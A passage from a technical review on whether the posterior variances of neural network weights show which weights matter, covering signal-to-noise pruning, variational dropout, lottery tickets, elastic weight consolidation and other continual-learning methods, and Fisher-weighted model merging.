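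An SNR based on marginal variances thus predicts the increase in loss from deleting a weight only if the other weights can adjust afterwards, and only for one deletion at a time. Deleting either of the paired weights raises the loss by 2.2, but deleting both raises it by about 439, because nothing is left to produce the output. Optimal Brain Surgeon accounts for this by recalculating the inverse Hessian after each deletion.

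Hassibi and Stork found strongly non-diagonal Hessians in every problem they examined. Their smallest test used a network of nine weights that had learned the "exclusive or" function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They compared deleting the smallest weight, the weight with the lowest diagonal saliency, and the weight chosen by Optimal Brain Surgeon. These were three different weights, and only deleting the one chosen by Optimal Brain Surgeon left a network that could still compute the function. Retraining could not repair the other two networks. When they repeated the test from other starting points, Optimal Brain Surgeon always chose a correct weight, and the simpler rules sometimes did.

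The method also worked on the MONK's problems, three small classification tasks used to compare learning algorithms. It reduced networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 without lowering their accuracy. On NETtalk, a network that learns to pronounce English text, Hassibi and Stork alternated pruning with retraining. This cut the network from 5,546 weights to 1,560 and lowered its test error from 5,259 to 4,701.

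The exact method cannot be used on large networks because the Hessian is too large. Hassibi and Stork built up the inverse one training example at a time, starting with a small constant on the Hessian's diagonal so that the inverse would exist. A Gaussian prior also adds a constant to the diagonal of the Laplace precision matrix.

### Pruning by signal-to-noise ratio

Mean-field training gives a mean and a standard deviation for every weight, so the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) requires no further computation. For a Gaussian posterior, each fitted variance is the weight's variance conditional on all the other weights, so SNR pruning is a Bayesian counterpart of Optimal Brain Damage.

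Graves, in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011), arrived at the rule by a different argument. Deleting a weight fixes it at zero, and this should do little harm if zero is a plausible value under the weight's distribution. Graves therefore divided the density at zero by the density at the mean and deleted the weight if the result was above a threshold γ:

exp(−μ²/(2σ²)) > γ

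This is equivalent to deleting every weight with |μ|/σ < λ, where λ = √(−2 ln γ). The negative logarithm of the left-hand side is ½(μ/σ)², the deletion cost derived above. As a rule of thumb, Graves suggested that λ could safely be as high as about 0.83. Above that value, zero is less probable than an average draw from the weight's distribution.

Graves tested the rule on TIMIT, a collection of recorded sentences, using a network with 139,536 weights. The network learned to identify phonemes, or speech sounds, from 3,696 sentences. The table gives the error on 192 test sentences.

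| Threshold λ | Weights left | Weights removed | Error after pruning | Error after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| 0.05 | 45.2% | 54.8% | 23.9% | 23.5% |
| 0.1 | 37.9% | 62.1% | 23.9% | 23.3% |
| 0.5 | 22.3% | 77.7% | 24.0% | 23.3% |
| 1 | 16.3% | 83.7% | 24.5% | 24.1% |
| 2 | 11.5% | 88.5% | 28.0% | 24.5% |

Removing more than three-quarters of the weights had almost no immediate effect, and the error rose sharply only above the suggested threshold. Retraining sometimes lowered the error below its original level. Graves suggested that removing weights reduces the noise in the gradients, since training no longer samples them. But the errors after retraining did not change steadily with the threshold, so the half-point improvement may be partly due to chance.

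Later papers describe this experiment differently. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* states that Graves pruned at most 11% of the weights while keeping good performance. The 11% seems to be the share of weights left, not the share removed, since the last row has 11.5% left. A slide presentation by Graves lists the same result as 88.5% pruned. *Compact Bayesian Neural Networks via pruned MCMC sampling* (Deo, Sisson and colleagues, 2025) puts the loss of performance at under 3%, which fits the relative rise from 23.8% to 24.5%.

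Blundell and colleagues applied the same rule to a larger network, with 2.4 million weights and two hidden layers of 1,200 units each. They trained it on MNIST with Bayes by Backprop, then deleted the weights with the lowest SNR without retraining.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4 million | 1.24% |
| 50% | 1.2 million | 1.24% |
| 75% | 600,000 | 1.24% |
| 95% | 120,000 | 1.29% |
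| 98% | 48,000 | 1.39% |

On 10,000 test images, the intact network made 124 mistakes, the network that kept 5% of its weights made 129, and the one that kept 2% made 139. The distribution of signal-to-noise ratios had two peaks, and the 75% cut-off fell between them. This suggests that training had separated the network's weights into a large group that had little effect on its output and a smaller group that its accuracy depended on.

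Low-SNR weights were expendable in this network, but the experiment did not compare the rule with deletion by the size of the mean alone, so it is unclear whether the variance helped to find them. The prior also made pruning easier, because it combined a wide Gaussian with a very narrow one centred on zero, which pulled many weights towards zero. Some of the expendable weights may also have belonged to units that variational training had already switched off.

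### Sparse variational dropout

Training can also push the SNRs apart deliberately, so that more weights become removable. Dropout is a common training method that randomly switches off units or weights at each step. Gaussian dropout instead multiplies them by random numbers centred on 1. In variational dropout, each weight has the posterior

q(w) = N(μ, αμ²)

so α = σ²/μ², the inverse of the squared SNR. Ordinary dropout that switches off a weight with probability p, and scales it up otherwise to keep the same mean, produces noise with α = p/(1 − p). An α of 1 thus corresponds to a dropout rate of 50% and an SNR of 1. An α of 19 corresponds to a rate of 95% and an SNR of 0.23.

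In *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017) learn a separate α for every weight. The prior is log-uniform, with density proportional to 1/|w|. It favours no particular scale, so the KL term depends only on α and not on the size of the weight. This term falls as α rises, so training increases the noise in a weight until the noise begins to damage the predictions. If a weight contributes little, its α grows very large and the weight can be removed.

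Ranking weights by α exactly reverses their SNR order. Molchanov and colleagues added pressure during training that turns weakly useful weights into removable ones.

A log-uniform prior is not a true probability distribution, because its total probability is infinite. *Bayesian Sparsification Methods for Deep Complex-valued Networks* (2020) describes a variant that replaces it with a Gaussian prior and learns a separate prior precision for each weight. At the best value of that precision, the KL term for a weight is

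½ log(1 + (μ/σ)²)

This penalty also depends only on the SNR. It is zero for a weight with a mean of zero, 0.80 at an SNR of 2 and 2.31 at an SNR of 10. Raising the SNR from 2 to 10 multiplies the predicted increase in loss from deleting the weight by 25 but the penalty by less than three, so training tends to favour a few weights with high SNR over many with low SNR.

On large networks, variational dropout has had only a small advantage over much simpler pruning. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared it with magnitude pruning, which deletes the weights with the smallest absolute values. It tested both methods on the image classifier ResNet-50 and on a Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. According to the survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), variational dropout did best in this comparison only when it removed more than 95% of the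 weights, and carefully tuned magnitude pruning was close behind even then. Variational dropout also took up to three times as long and used twice as much memory. ResNet-50 classified 76.5% of the images correctly after magnitude pruning removed 80% of its weights.

### The case for keeping high-variance weights

Nalisnick, Anandkumar and Smyth (2015), in *A Scale Mixture Perspective of Multiplicative Noise in Neural Networks*, drew the opposite conclusion from training with noise and proposed keeping weights with a large posterior variance. They took a large variance to mean that the network works well over a wide range of values for a weight, and so regarded the weight as robust. Their rule, signal-plus-robustness, deletes the weights with the smallest |μ| + σ.

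The argument starts by giving each weight a Gaussian prior and multiplying the weight by random noise. The product behaves like a weight whose prior has a random variance. Nalisnick and colleagues estimated that variance from the data and derived the penalty that the noise implicitly places on the weights. In simplified form, for a single weight close to its mean, the penalty is proportional to

μ² / (μ² + σ²)

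A weight can reduce this penalty by shrinking towards zero or having a large variance. The researchers concluded that noisy training makes weights either sparse or insensitive to rescaling, and that both large means and large variances are signs of quality.

The formula accurately describes what noisy training encourages, but it only weakly supports a pruning rule. In terms of the SNR, the penalty is SNR²/(1 + SNR²), so it is lowest for the weights that SNR pruning deletes first. Noisy training encourages weights that the network can do without, since dropout repeatedly sets them to zero. If the network still performs well when a weight is repeatedly zeroed, there is reason to expect that deleting it permanently will do little harm.

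Two example weights show how far the rules disagree. The first has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.01.

| Score | First weight (2, 1) | Second weight (0.1, 0.01) | Weight deleted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted deletion cost | 2 | 50 | First |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 2 | 10 | First |
| Signal-plus-robustness | 3 | 0.11 | Second |
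| Absolute mean | 2 | 0.1 | Second |

The second weight is small, but the loss curves so sharply around it that setting it to zero moves it ten standard deviations. This could happen if the weight multiplies a very large input. Signal-plus-robustness therefore deletes the wrong weight under the quadratic approximation, with the other weights fixed and σ² as the conditional variance.

Signal-plus-robustness also depends on the units of measurement, as magnitude pruning does. Suppose the first weight multiplies a length in metres and someone converts the data to centimetres. The inputs become 100 times larger, so a weight 100 times smaller gives the same output. If the prior changes to match, the weight's mean becomes 0.02 and its standard deviation 0.01. The SNR is still 2, but the signal-plus-robustness score falls from 3 to 0.03, and the rule would now delete this weight before the other.

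### Why signal-plus-robustness won its first tests

Despite these objections, signal-plus-robustness clearly beat the SNR in the experiments of Nalisnick and colleagues. They used three datasets:

- MNIST's handwritten digits.
- 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, represented by counts of 5,000 words, which the network classified as positive or negative.
- About 510,000 songs from the Million Song Dataset, described by 90 audio features, for which the network predicted a numerical value.

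The researchers trained each network with dropout, then turned dropout off and drew 10,000 samples of the weights with Langevin dynamics. They calculated each weight's mean and standard deviation from these samples and deleted weights in the order each rule gave, without retraining. On every dataset, pruning by signal-plus-robustness could remove at least 20 percentage points more of the weights before the test error rose catastrophically. The gap was widest for the film reviews. On the digits and reviews, the pruned networks also matched or beat smaller networks trained to imitate the full one, for reductions of up to about 50%.

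One possible explanation is that the experiments combined marginal variances with pruning that left the other weights fixed. A weight's marginal variance is its spread across posterior samples, and the increase in loss predicted from it assumes that the other weights adjust after the deletion. Weights that can substitute for one another have large marginal variances and low SNRs, so SNR pruning removes them early and may remove a whole group together. In the example with paired features, the predicted increase in loss from deleting both weights was 4.4, but the actual increase was 439. Signal-plus-robustness would tend to keep such weights because their variances are large.

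The samples may also have given poor estimates of the variances. Langevin dynamics moves slowly through flat regions, and Nalisnick and colleagues reduced the step size over time, so the measured spread of a weakly constrained weight could depend on the length of the run instead of the posterior. The researchers suspected that calculating these quantities had limited another of their experiments.

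Nalisnick and colleagues believed that the SNR's bias toward weights that the data determine very precisely was stronger for the film reviews because most words are absent from most reviews. A common word's weight can have a high SNR even if it is small, while the weight for a rare but telling word has a wide posterior. Deleting one rare word's weight affects few reviews, but deleting thousands of these weights could affect most reviews.

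It is also unclear whether the standard deviation contributed anything to the result. If the standard deviations are much smaller than the means, or nearly equal across weights, ranking by |μ| + σ is almost the same as ranking by |μ|. The experiments did not include magnitude pruning, so the advantage could have come entirely from the means.

### Later tests of the two rules

Deo and colleagues compared the rules directly in very small networks, with 32 to 1,852 parameters. They drew 50,000 samples using a Langevin sampler with an acceptance test, pruned the network, and drew another 1,000 samples of the remaining weights. The last step lets those weights adjust, as the formula that estimates the effect of pruning from marginal variances assumes.

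The table shows results after removing 75% of the parameters and resampling, averaged over 30 runs. The first three rows give prediction errors (lower is better), and the others give accuracy. In the two reef datasets, the network identifies types of rock and sediment in drill cores.

| Dataset | Random deletion | Signal-plus-robustness | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunspots | 0.167 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
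| Lazer | 0.231 | 0.106 | 0.149 |
| Abalone, numerical | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.081 |
| Ionosphere | 56.8% | 78.6% | 77.4% |
| Iris | 32.8% | 79.2% | 84.8% |
| Abalone, four classes | 74.4% | 78.1% | 78.6% |
| Great Barrier Reef cores | 49.7% | 54.4% | 56.1% |
| Tahiti reef cores | 23.8% | 28.8% | 31.5% |

Both rules were better than random deletion, but neither was consistently better than the other. Deo and colleagues concluded that the SNR works best for classification and signal-plus-robustness for numerical predictions, but the evidence for this is weak. The SNR did slightly worse on Ionosphere, a classification task, and with only 25% or 50% of the parameters removed, it matched or slightly beat signal-plus-robustness on all three numerical tasks. The results also varied widely between runs. On the Lazer data, where the gap looks largest, the standard deviation of the SNR result was 0.147,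 about as large as the average error.

Resampling often mattered far more than the choice of pruning rule. After SNR pruning removed half of the Ionosphere network's parameters, its accuracy was 61%, and resampling raised it to 90%. One would expect this if the parameters were strongly correlated and the remaining ones could compensate for those removed.

In *Bootstrap Your Own Variance*, Turishcheva, Ramapuram and colleagues (2023) compared SNR pruning with magnitude pruning, which the early papers had not done. They trained vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, on ImageNet without labels, and used a version of Bayes by Backprop to obtain the variances. Without retraining, SNR pruning gave up to 12% better accuracy than magnitude pruning, with a network that was also 25% sparser. The variance can therefore add useful information when the remaining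 weights are not retrained.

Turishcheva and colleagues also found that the standard deviations in each layer depended strongly on the prior, while the SNRs changed similarly during training under different priors. Scaling the mean and standard deviation by the same factor leaves the SNR unchanged, so it is a safer basis for comparison than the variance.

In a small network for classifying radio galaxies, however, SNR pruning removed fewer weights than another method. *Weight Pruning and Uncertainty in Radio Galaxy Classification* (Mohan and Scaife, 2021) reports that SNR pruning could remove 30% of the weights in the fully connected layers without a significant loss of performance, while combining magnitude with the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, a measure of curvature, could remove 60%. The Fisher values alone did not allow much pruning, because many were close to zero and so gave little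 basis for choosing between weights.

Pruning can damage a network's uncertainty estimates even when it preserves accuracy. Both of Mohan and Scaife's methods raised the predictive uncertainty and made it a worse guide to actual errors. The calibration error of the total uncertainty was 9.7% before pruning, 14.4% after SNR pruning and 13.4% after the Fisher-based method. The calibration of the epistemic part changed little. A weight that can be removed without reducing accuracy may therefore still matter to someone who relies on the network's probabilities.

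### Bayesian lottery tickets

Another way to test a pruning score is to retrain the network fully after removing weights. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large network contains a sparse subnetwork, called a winning ticket, that can match the full network's accuracy when trained from the same initial weights. Researchers look for a winning ticket by training the network, deleting the lowest-scoring weights, resetting the others to their initial values, and repeating.

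Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, applied this procedure to mean-field networks on CIFAR-10. They used two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG11, and a small vision transformer, ViT-tiny. Each round removed 20% of the remaining weights, so that about 1.2% were left at the end. They compared three scores:

- The SNR, |μ|/σ.
- The size of the mean, |μ|.
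- The combined size √(μ² + σ²), which, like signal-plus-robustness, favours weights with large variances.

In VGG11, the choice of score made no visible difference. In ResNet-18, the SNR and the size of the mean performed alike, but accuracy under the combined score fell quickly once more than 98% of the weights were removed. The scores differed most clearly in ViT-tiny, where accuracy under the SNR and the size of the mean improved until half of the weights were removed and declined only after 90%, while accuracy under the combined score fell steadily from the start.

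Kuhn and colleagues concluded that pruning should rely mainly on the size of the mean and only secondarily on the standard deviation. The ViT-tiny results are also evidence against treating large variance as a reason to keep a weight. The study did not test signal-plus-robustness. For the two example weights, the combined scores are 2.24 and 0.10, so the same weight would be deleted under either rule.

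The evidence that the variance mattered little is limited in several ways. Kuhn and colleagues gave the standard deviations small starting values and reduced the KL term to a tenth of its normal strength. If the standard deviations stayed small and similar across weights, the SNR and the size of the mean would rank the weights in nearly the same order, even if the variance could be useful under other settings. The error bars came from repeated predictions by the same trained networks, so they exclude differences between training runs. Because every round retrained the network from its initial weights, the experiment tested which connections are worth having, not how much removing a weight harms a trained network.

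In further experiments, Kuhn and colleagues kept the number of weights in each layer of a winning ticket but chose their positions at random. Accuracy remained comparable in the two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG11, although the original ticket was still the best. This suggests that the choice of individual weights mattered less than expected in those networks. In ViT-tiny, the random choice did much worse.

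The researchers also searched for tickets in ordinary networks, whose weights have no variances, and trained only the final sparse network as a Bayesian one. For ResNet-18 and VGG11, this was about as accurate as using Bayesian training throughout, but it did less well for ViT-tiny. It also took much less computation. One round of training VGG11 took 72 minutes with weight distributions and 13 minutes without them.

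## Low variance as a reason to keep a weight unchanged

Pruning tests a weight's importance by deleting it, while continual learning can test it by protecting the weight from change. In continual learning, a network learns a series of tasks without returning to earlier data. Ordinary training on a new task usually ruins performance on the old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If the old task depends on the weights with low posterior variance, keeping those weights nearly unchanged should preserve performance on it while the high-variance weights change to fit the new task.

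### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, turned this idea into a method called elastic weight consolidation (EWC). Let A be the old data and B the new data. If the two are independent given the weights, Bayes' rule gives

log p(w | A, B) = log p(B | w) + log p(w | A) + constant

The old data appear only in the second term, so the posterior from the first task becomes the prior for the second. EWC replaces this posterior with a diagonal Laplace approximation at the old weights w*, taking the precisions from the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. Finding the most probable weights then means minimising

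L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here L_B is the loss on the new task and Fᵢ is the Fisher value of weight i, whose reciprocal estimates the weight's conditional variance. The penalty pulls each weight towards its old value like a spring, and the spring is stiffer where the variance is smaller. Bayes' rule implies λ = 1 if the Fisher values are sums over the old examples, but in practice researchers tune λ.

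When the three-feature model is trained without a prior, its weights w₁ and w₂ have Fisher values of 98 and 2. In the new task, both features are always on together and the outputs are 1 higher than the old weights predict. The sum of the two weights must therefore rise by 1 to fit the new data.

| Training on the new task | Change in w₁ | Change in w₂ | Rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
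| EWC, with enough new data to fix the sum | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

If a new loss has the same slope for two weights, gradient descent moves them equally. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) instead moves each weight in proportion to its variance, so the one with lower variance changes less.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on permuted MNIST, where each task shuffles the pixels of every digit image in a different fixed way. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. An equal penalty on every weight reduced forgetting but restricted the network too much for it to learn the second task. With EWC, the network learned the new task and retained the old one, so the benefit came from penalizing weights differently, not just from staying near the old solution. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, which shares the original paper's title, *Overcoming catastrophic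 forgetting in neural networks*, also found much less forgetting than with ordinary training, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

In a harder test, agents learned ten Atari games in turn. Human-level play on all ten would give a total score of 10, but agents without EWC stayed below 1. Agents with EWC learned several of the games but did not match ten separately trained networks.

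To find out why, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of an agent trained on one game. Noise scaled to the estimated variances harmed performance less than equal noise on all weights, so the Fisher values were informative. But noise confined to weights with a Fisher value of zero, which should have had no effect, was just as harmful as the scaled noise. They concluded that EWC was overconfident that some weights were unimportant. They also describe this as underestimating the uncertainty of the parameters, but for these weights EWC overestimates it, because a Fisher value of zero implies an infinite variance and the true variance must be smaller.

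### Variational continual learning

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Variational Continual Learning*, applied the same recursion to mean-field posteriors. Variational continual learning (VCL) uses the objective of Bayes by Backprop, with the previous posterior in place of the prior:

F_t = KL[q_t(w) ‖ q_{t−1}(w)] − E_{q_t}[log p(D_t | w)]

In variational continual learning (VCL), moving a weight's mean by d adds d²/(2σ²) to the KL term, where σ is the weight's old standard deviation. This is the elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalty with a fitted precision, 1/σ², in place of the Fisher value. VCL also penalises changes in the standard deviation, and it has no penalty strength λ to tune.

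The comparison below includes synaptic intelligence (SI), a rule that doesn't use a posterior. SI estimates how much each weight's changes reduced the training loss, and protects the weights that contributed most. In the two "split" benchmarks, each task is to tell two digits or two letters apart. The figures are average accuracies over all tasks, measured after training on the last one.

| Benchmark | VCL | EWC | Diagonal Laplace | SI |
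|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST, 10 tasks | 90% | 84% | 82% | 86% |
| Split MNIST, 5 tasks | 97.0% | 63.1% | 61.2% | 98.9% |
| Split notMNIST, 5 tasks | 92% | 71% | 63% | 94% |

VCL beat both Laplace-based methods on every benchmark, but SI beat VCL on the split benchmarks. Storing a few old examples raised VCL's accuracy to 93%, 98.4% and 96%, though the network then relies on old data as well as its variances.

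The low EWC scores may reflect the training setup more than the method. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) reports 99.1% on Split MNIST with EWC and 85.4% with no protection, both with a larger network and different settings. VCL's results also depend on training. *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* (2019) reports much better accuracy for VCL on both MNIST benchmarks.

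### Learning rates that follow the variance

*Uncertainty-guided Continual Learning with Bayesian Neural Networks* protects low-variance weights by reducing their learning rates. After each task, it multiplies the learning rate of each weight's mean by the weight's standard deviation. A weight with a standard deviation of 0.1 then has a fifth of the learning rate of one with 0.5. The method has no penalty for moving a weight away from its old value, so a low-variance weight could still change substantially if training continues long enough.

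The table compares this rule with EWC and with hard attention masks (HAT), which are trained to protect the units that earlier tasks used and don't involve a posterior. The last column shows results for the same Bayesian network with ordinary learning rates.

| Task sequence | Variance-scaled rates | HAT | EWC | Bayesian, unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 99.6% | 99.6% | 95.8% | 93.4% |
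| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, alternating | 79.4% | 78.3% | 72.5% | 68.9% |
| Eight image datasets | 84.0% | 81.6% | 50.7% | 43.1% |

On the eight datasets, the result nearly equals the 84.1% the Bayesian network reached when trained on all the data together. But standard deviations are usually below 1, so the rule lowers the learning rate of nearly every weight. The comparison doesn't include a network with all its learning rates reduced equally, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from giving weights different rates.

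Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried measuring importance by the signal-to-noise ratio, which gave 98.4% accuracy on a two-task version of Split MNIST, compared with 99.2% for the standard deviation alone. The gap is small, but there is a reason to expect it. Moving a weight by a distance d increases the loss by d²/(2σ²), which depends on the weight's variance but not its mean, whereas the increase from deleting a weight depends on both.

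*Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* (2025) derives a related rule in which the variance replaces the learning rate. Each mean moves by −σ² times its gradient, plus a weak pull towards the prior. The weight with a standard deviation of 0.5 would then learn 25 times as fast as the one with a standard deviation of 0.1. The rule can be applied without knowing when one task ends and the next begins.

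### Correlated weights

EWC, VCL and the learning-rate rules all treat weights as independent. In the earlier example with two features that are always on together, each weight has a Fisher value of 98. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 changes no old output, yet the EWC penalty with λ = 1 is 98. Raising both by 1 gives the same penalty, although it raises the old loss by 196. The diagonal penalty therefore discourages some harmless changes and is too small for some harmful ones.

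Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018) answered this objection in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* by using a Kronecker-factored posterior, which keeps correlations between weights within each layer. Their network maintained over 90% accuracy across 50 permuted MNIST tasks and did much better than related methods. This is some of the best evidence for the Bayesian account, because a closer approximation to the posterior preserved more of the network's performance on old tasks.

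### How the Fisher values are computed

Papers that use EWC rarely explain how they calculate the Fisher information, and van de Ven found five versions in use. The exact version averages the squared gradient over every possible label, weighted by the network's probability for that label. Versions that need less computation sample one label, use only the true label (the empirical Fisher), or add up the gradients of a whole batch before squaring. Adding first, as popular software libraries do, can change the result completely, since gradients of +1 and −1 have a mean square of 1 but a sum of zero.

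van de Ven compared the versions on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes, with the best λ for each.

| Fisher calculation | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all examples | 84.9% | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 examples | 84.6% | 668 s |
| One sampled label | 83.8% | 817 s |
| True label | 83.3% | 817 s |
| True label, batches of 128 | 83.4% | 667 s |
| No protection | 69.5% | 627 s |

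Each EWC accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the order of the five versions is uncertain, but all of them clearly beat no protection. The exact calculation on 500 examples takes no longer than the batch version, so there is little reason to use the batch version. On Split MNIST, the batch version also needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one did, so a λ copied from another paper can make EWC fail.

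### Confident predictions

The empirical Fisher can also make weights seem free to change even though they make the network sure of its old answers. In a two-class network, an old example contributes in proportion to (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the correct class. If the sensitivities are equal, an example at 99% confidence therefore contributes 1/2,500 as much as one at 50%. With the exact Fisher, it contributes about 1/25 as much.

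In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, Liu and Chang (2026) reverse the signs of the output scores when computing importance, so that confident correct answers produce large gradients. This fix has no Bayesian derivation. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, their network learned 50 classes, then ten more at a time, and had to choose among all the classes seen so far. Its final accuracy was 66.2%, against 11.4% for EWC and 21.1% for memory aware synapses (MAS), which protects the weights to which the outputs are most sensitive. Part of the gap may come from the software, because Liu and Chang built on PyCIL, one of the libraries in which van de Ven found the batch calculation.

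Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, derives the EWC penalty without using a posterior. The derivation starts by requiring that the loss on each old example stay the same. For a small change d in the weights, that loss changes by approximately gᵀd, where g is its gradient. Squaring this change and averaging over the examples gives dᵀFd, where F is the empirical Fisher matrix. The success of EWC therefore does not prove that its Fisher values are good estimates of posterior precision.

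Wiest's correction divides each example's contribution by the squared size of the loss gradient at the network's output, so confident examples count about as much as others. On ImageNet-R, a set of artistic and other unusual renderings of objects, it was 2.00 points more accurate than EWC (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). The two methods performed about equally on a language benchmark. In a separate comparison on ImageNet-R, Liu and Chang's method scored 56.9%, below EWC's 59.8%, so its large advantage does not hold everywhere.

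A defender of the Bayesian view can reply that low curvature around a confident prediction accurately describes the loss for small changes in the weights, but not once training moves them far enough that the loss is no longer quadratic. The error comes from the local Gaussian approximation, and a better posterior would avoid it.

### Rules without a posterior

SI has outperformed VCL, but this may not show that weights can be protected without Bayesian quantities. Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, found that SI works for a different reason from the stated one. At each step, SI multiplies a weight's gradient by the weight's movement. Both depend on the same batch of data, so the noise in the gradient is squared instead of averaging out. The resulting bias was five to six times larger than the quantity SI aims to measure.

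Benzing then tested SI's bias separately from the rest of SI on a sequence of six CIFAR tasks. Ordinary SI reached 74.4%, the bias alone 75.1%, and SI without the bias 72.5%. The bias is roughly proportional to the square root of the Fisher value, and so is the importance score in MAS. For a Gaussian posterior, this square root is 1/σ, the measure that Ebrahimi and colleagues use. SI and MAS therefore protect mostly the same weights as a Bayesian rule would, though HAT remains an exception.

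However, the exact Bayesian penalty strengths seem unnecessary. In the same test, EWC reached 73.1% with Fisher values and 73.5% with their square roots. For Fisher values of 98 and 2, taking square roots cuts the ratio of the penalties from 49 to 7 but keeps the weights in the same order. Benzing knew of no theoretical justification for the square root in this setting.

Better inference may not be enough to prevent forgetting either. *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* (2023) describes an experiment that drew HMC samples after each task, fitted a density to them and used it as the next prior, but the network still forgot. The fitted density was an approximation, so the exact posterior might have done better. However, the paper also shows that exact inference can forget if the model is wrong. For example, if a model that predicts a single constant sees 100 examples with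 an output of 0 and then 100 with an output of 10, its posterior mean is about 5, which is wrong for both tasks. *A Unifying Bayesian View of Continual Learning* (2019) reports that methods built on approximate posteriors from earlier tasks fail in realistic tests, and proposes changing the likelihood term instead.

### Merging fine-tuned models

Precision can also decide how to combine networks that learned their tasks separately. *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging* (2021) looks for the single set of weights that is most probable under all the models' approximate posteriors. With diagonal Gaussians, the solution for weight i is

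wᵢ = Σₘ Fₘᵢ wₘᵢ / Σₘ Fₘᵢ

where m runs over the models. If one model has a weight of 1 with precision 98 and another has 3 with precision 2, the merged weight is 1.04. A plain average, which is the special case of equal precisions, gives 2. The method works only for models that started from the same weights, because a Fisher value describes the loss only near one solution.

Recent results for this method are modest. *Fine-Grained Model Merging via Modular Expert Recombination* compares several ways of merging models fine-tuned on seven language tasks, and the average scores come from its 2026 results:

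| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Separate models, not merged | 82.0 |
| Task Arithmetic | 69.7 |
| RegMean | 68.8 |
| Fisher merging | 58.7 |
| Plain averaging | 56.1 |

Fisher merging gained less than three points over plain averaging and did worse on two of the seven tasks. Task Arithmetic, which adds up scaled versions of the changes from fine-tuning and uses no posterior, did far better. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes RegMean as matching the models' outputs using activation covariances. For a linear layer, these covariances have the same form as the posterior precision XᵀX, including the off-diagonal entries. RegMean's lead over Fisher merging suggests that correlations matter here too, although the methods also differ in other ways.

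The best estimate of precision also seems to depend on what it is used for. *Merging by Matching Models in Task Parameter Subspaces* (2023) reports that the empirical Fisher worked better than the exact one for merging, the opposite of van de Ven's ranking for EWC. *Fishers for Free* (2025) replaced the Fisher with the record of squared gradients that the optimiser keeps during training. This worked considerably better than Fisher merging, though the advantage could shrink if the models had not finished training.

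### What past data constrain

A low variance means that past data constrain a weight, not that the weight has a function a person could name. Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured the overlap between the Fisher values of two permuted MNIST tasks. When the shuffling covered most of the image, the tasks relied on different weights in the early layers but shared many near the output, where both had to produce the same ten digit labels. The overlap identifies weights that both tasks constrain, but not what those weights compute. A Fisher value is also an average over inputs, so a weight that matters for one kind of image can have the same value as a weight that matters for two unrelated kinds.

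The data may even constrain a weight because some labels are wrong. Wiest mislabelled 5% of the points in two groups, then trained small networks to separate the groups. The networks fitted the mislabelled points badly, so those points had large gradients and contributed 78% of the summed diagonal empirical Fisher values. An EWC penalty built from those values would mostly protect the networks' responses to mislabelled points.

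## When variance reflects the prior, the scaling or the approximation

A weight's variance also depends on factors unrelated to the training data, such as the scale of the weights around a hidden unit, how the units are numbered, the prior and the approximation method. Two networks that compute the same function and were trained on the same examples can therefore have very different variances.

### Rescaling a hidden unit

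The smallest network with this problem has one hidden unit, with an incoming weight u and an outgoing weight v:

f(x) = v · ReLU(ux)

Multiplying u by 10 makes the unit's output 10 times larger, and dividing v by 10 cancels the change, so the function stays the same for every input. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed that multiplying u by α and dividing v by α divides the curvature of the loss for u by α² and multiplies the curvature for v by α². With α = 10, the conditional variance of u becomes 100 times larger and that of v 100 times smaller.

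Suppose u = v = 1 fits the data exactly, the squares of the positive inputs sum to 100, and the noise variance is 1. The table compares this network with its rescaled copy. The first two rows use the data alone, and the last two add a Gaussian prior with variance 1 for each weight.

| Quantity | u = 1 | v = 1 | u = 10 | v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional variance, no prior | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0001 |
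| SNR from that variance | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Marginal variance, with prior | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.0002 |
| SNR from that variance | 1.4 | 1.4 | 10 | 7.1 |

The rescaling doesn't change the SNR when there is no prior, but it does when the prior is fixed. To keep the SNR the same, the prior variance would have to become 100 for u and 0.01 for v.

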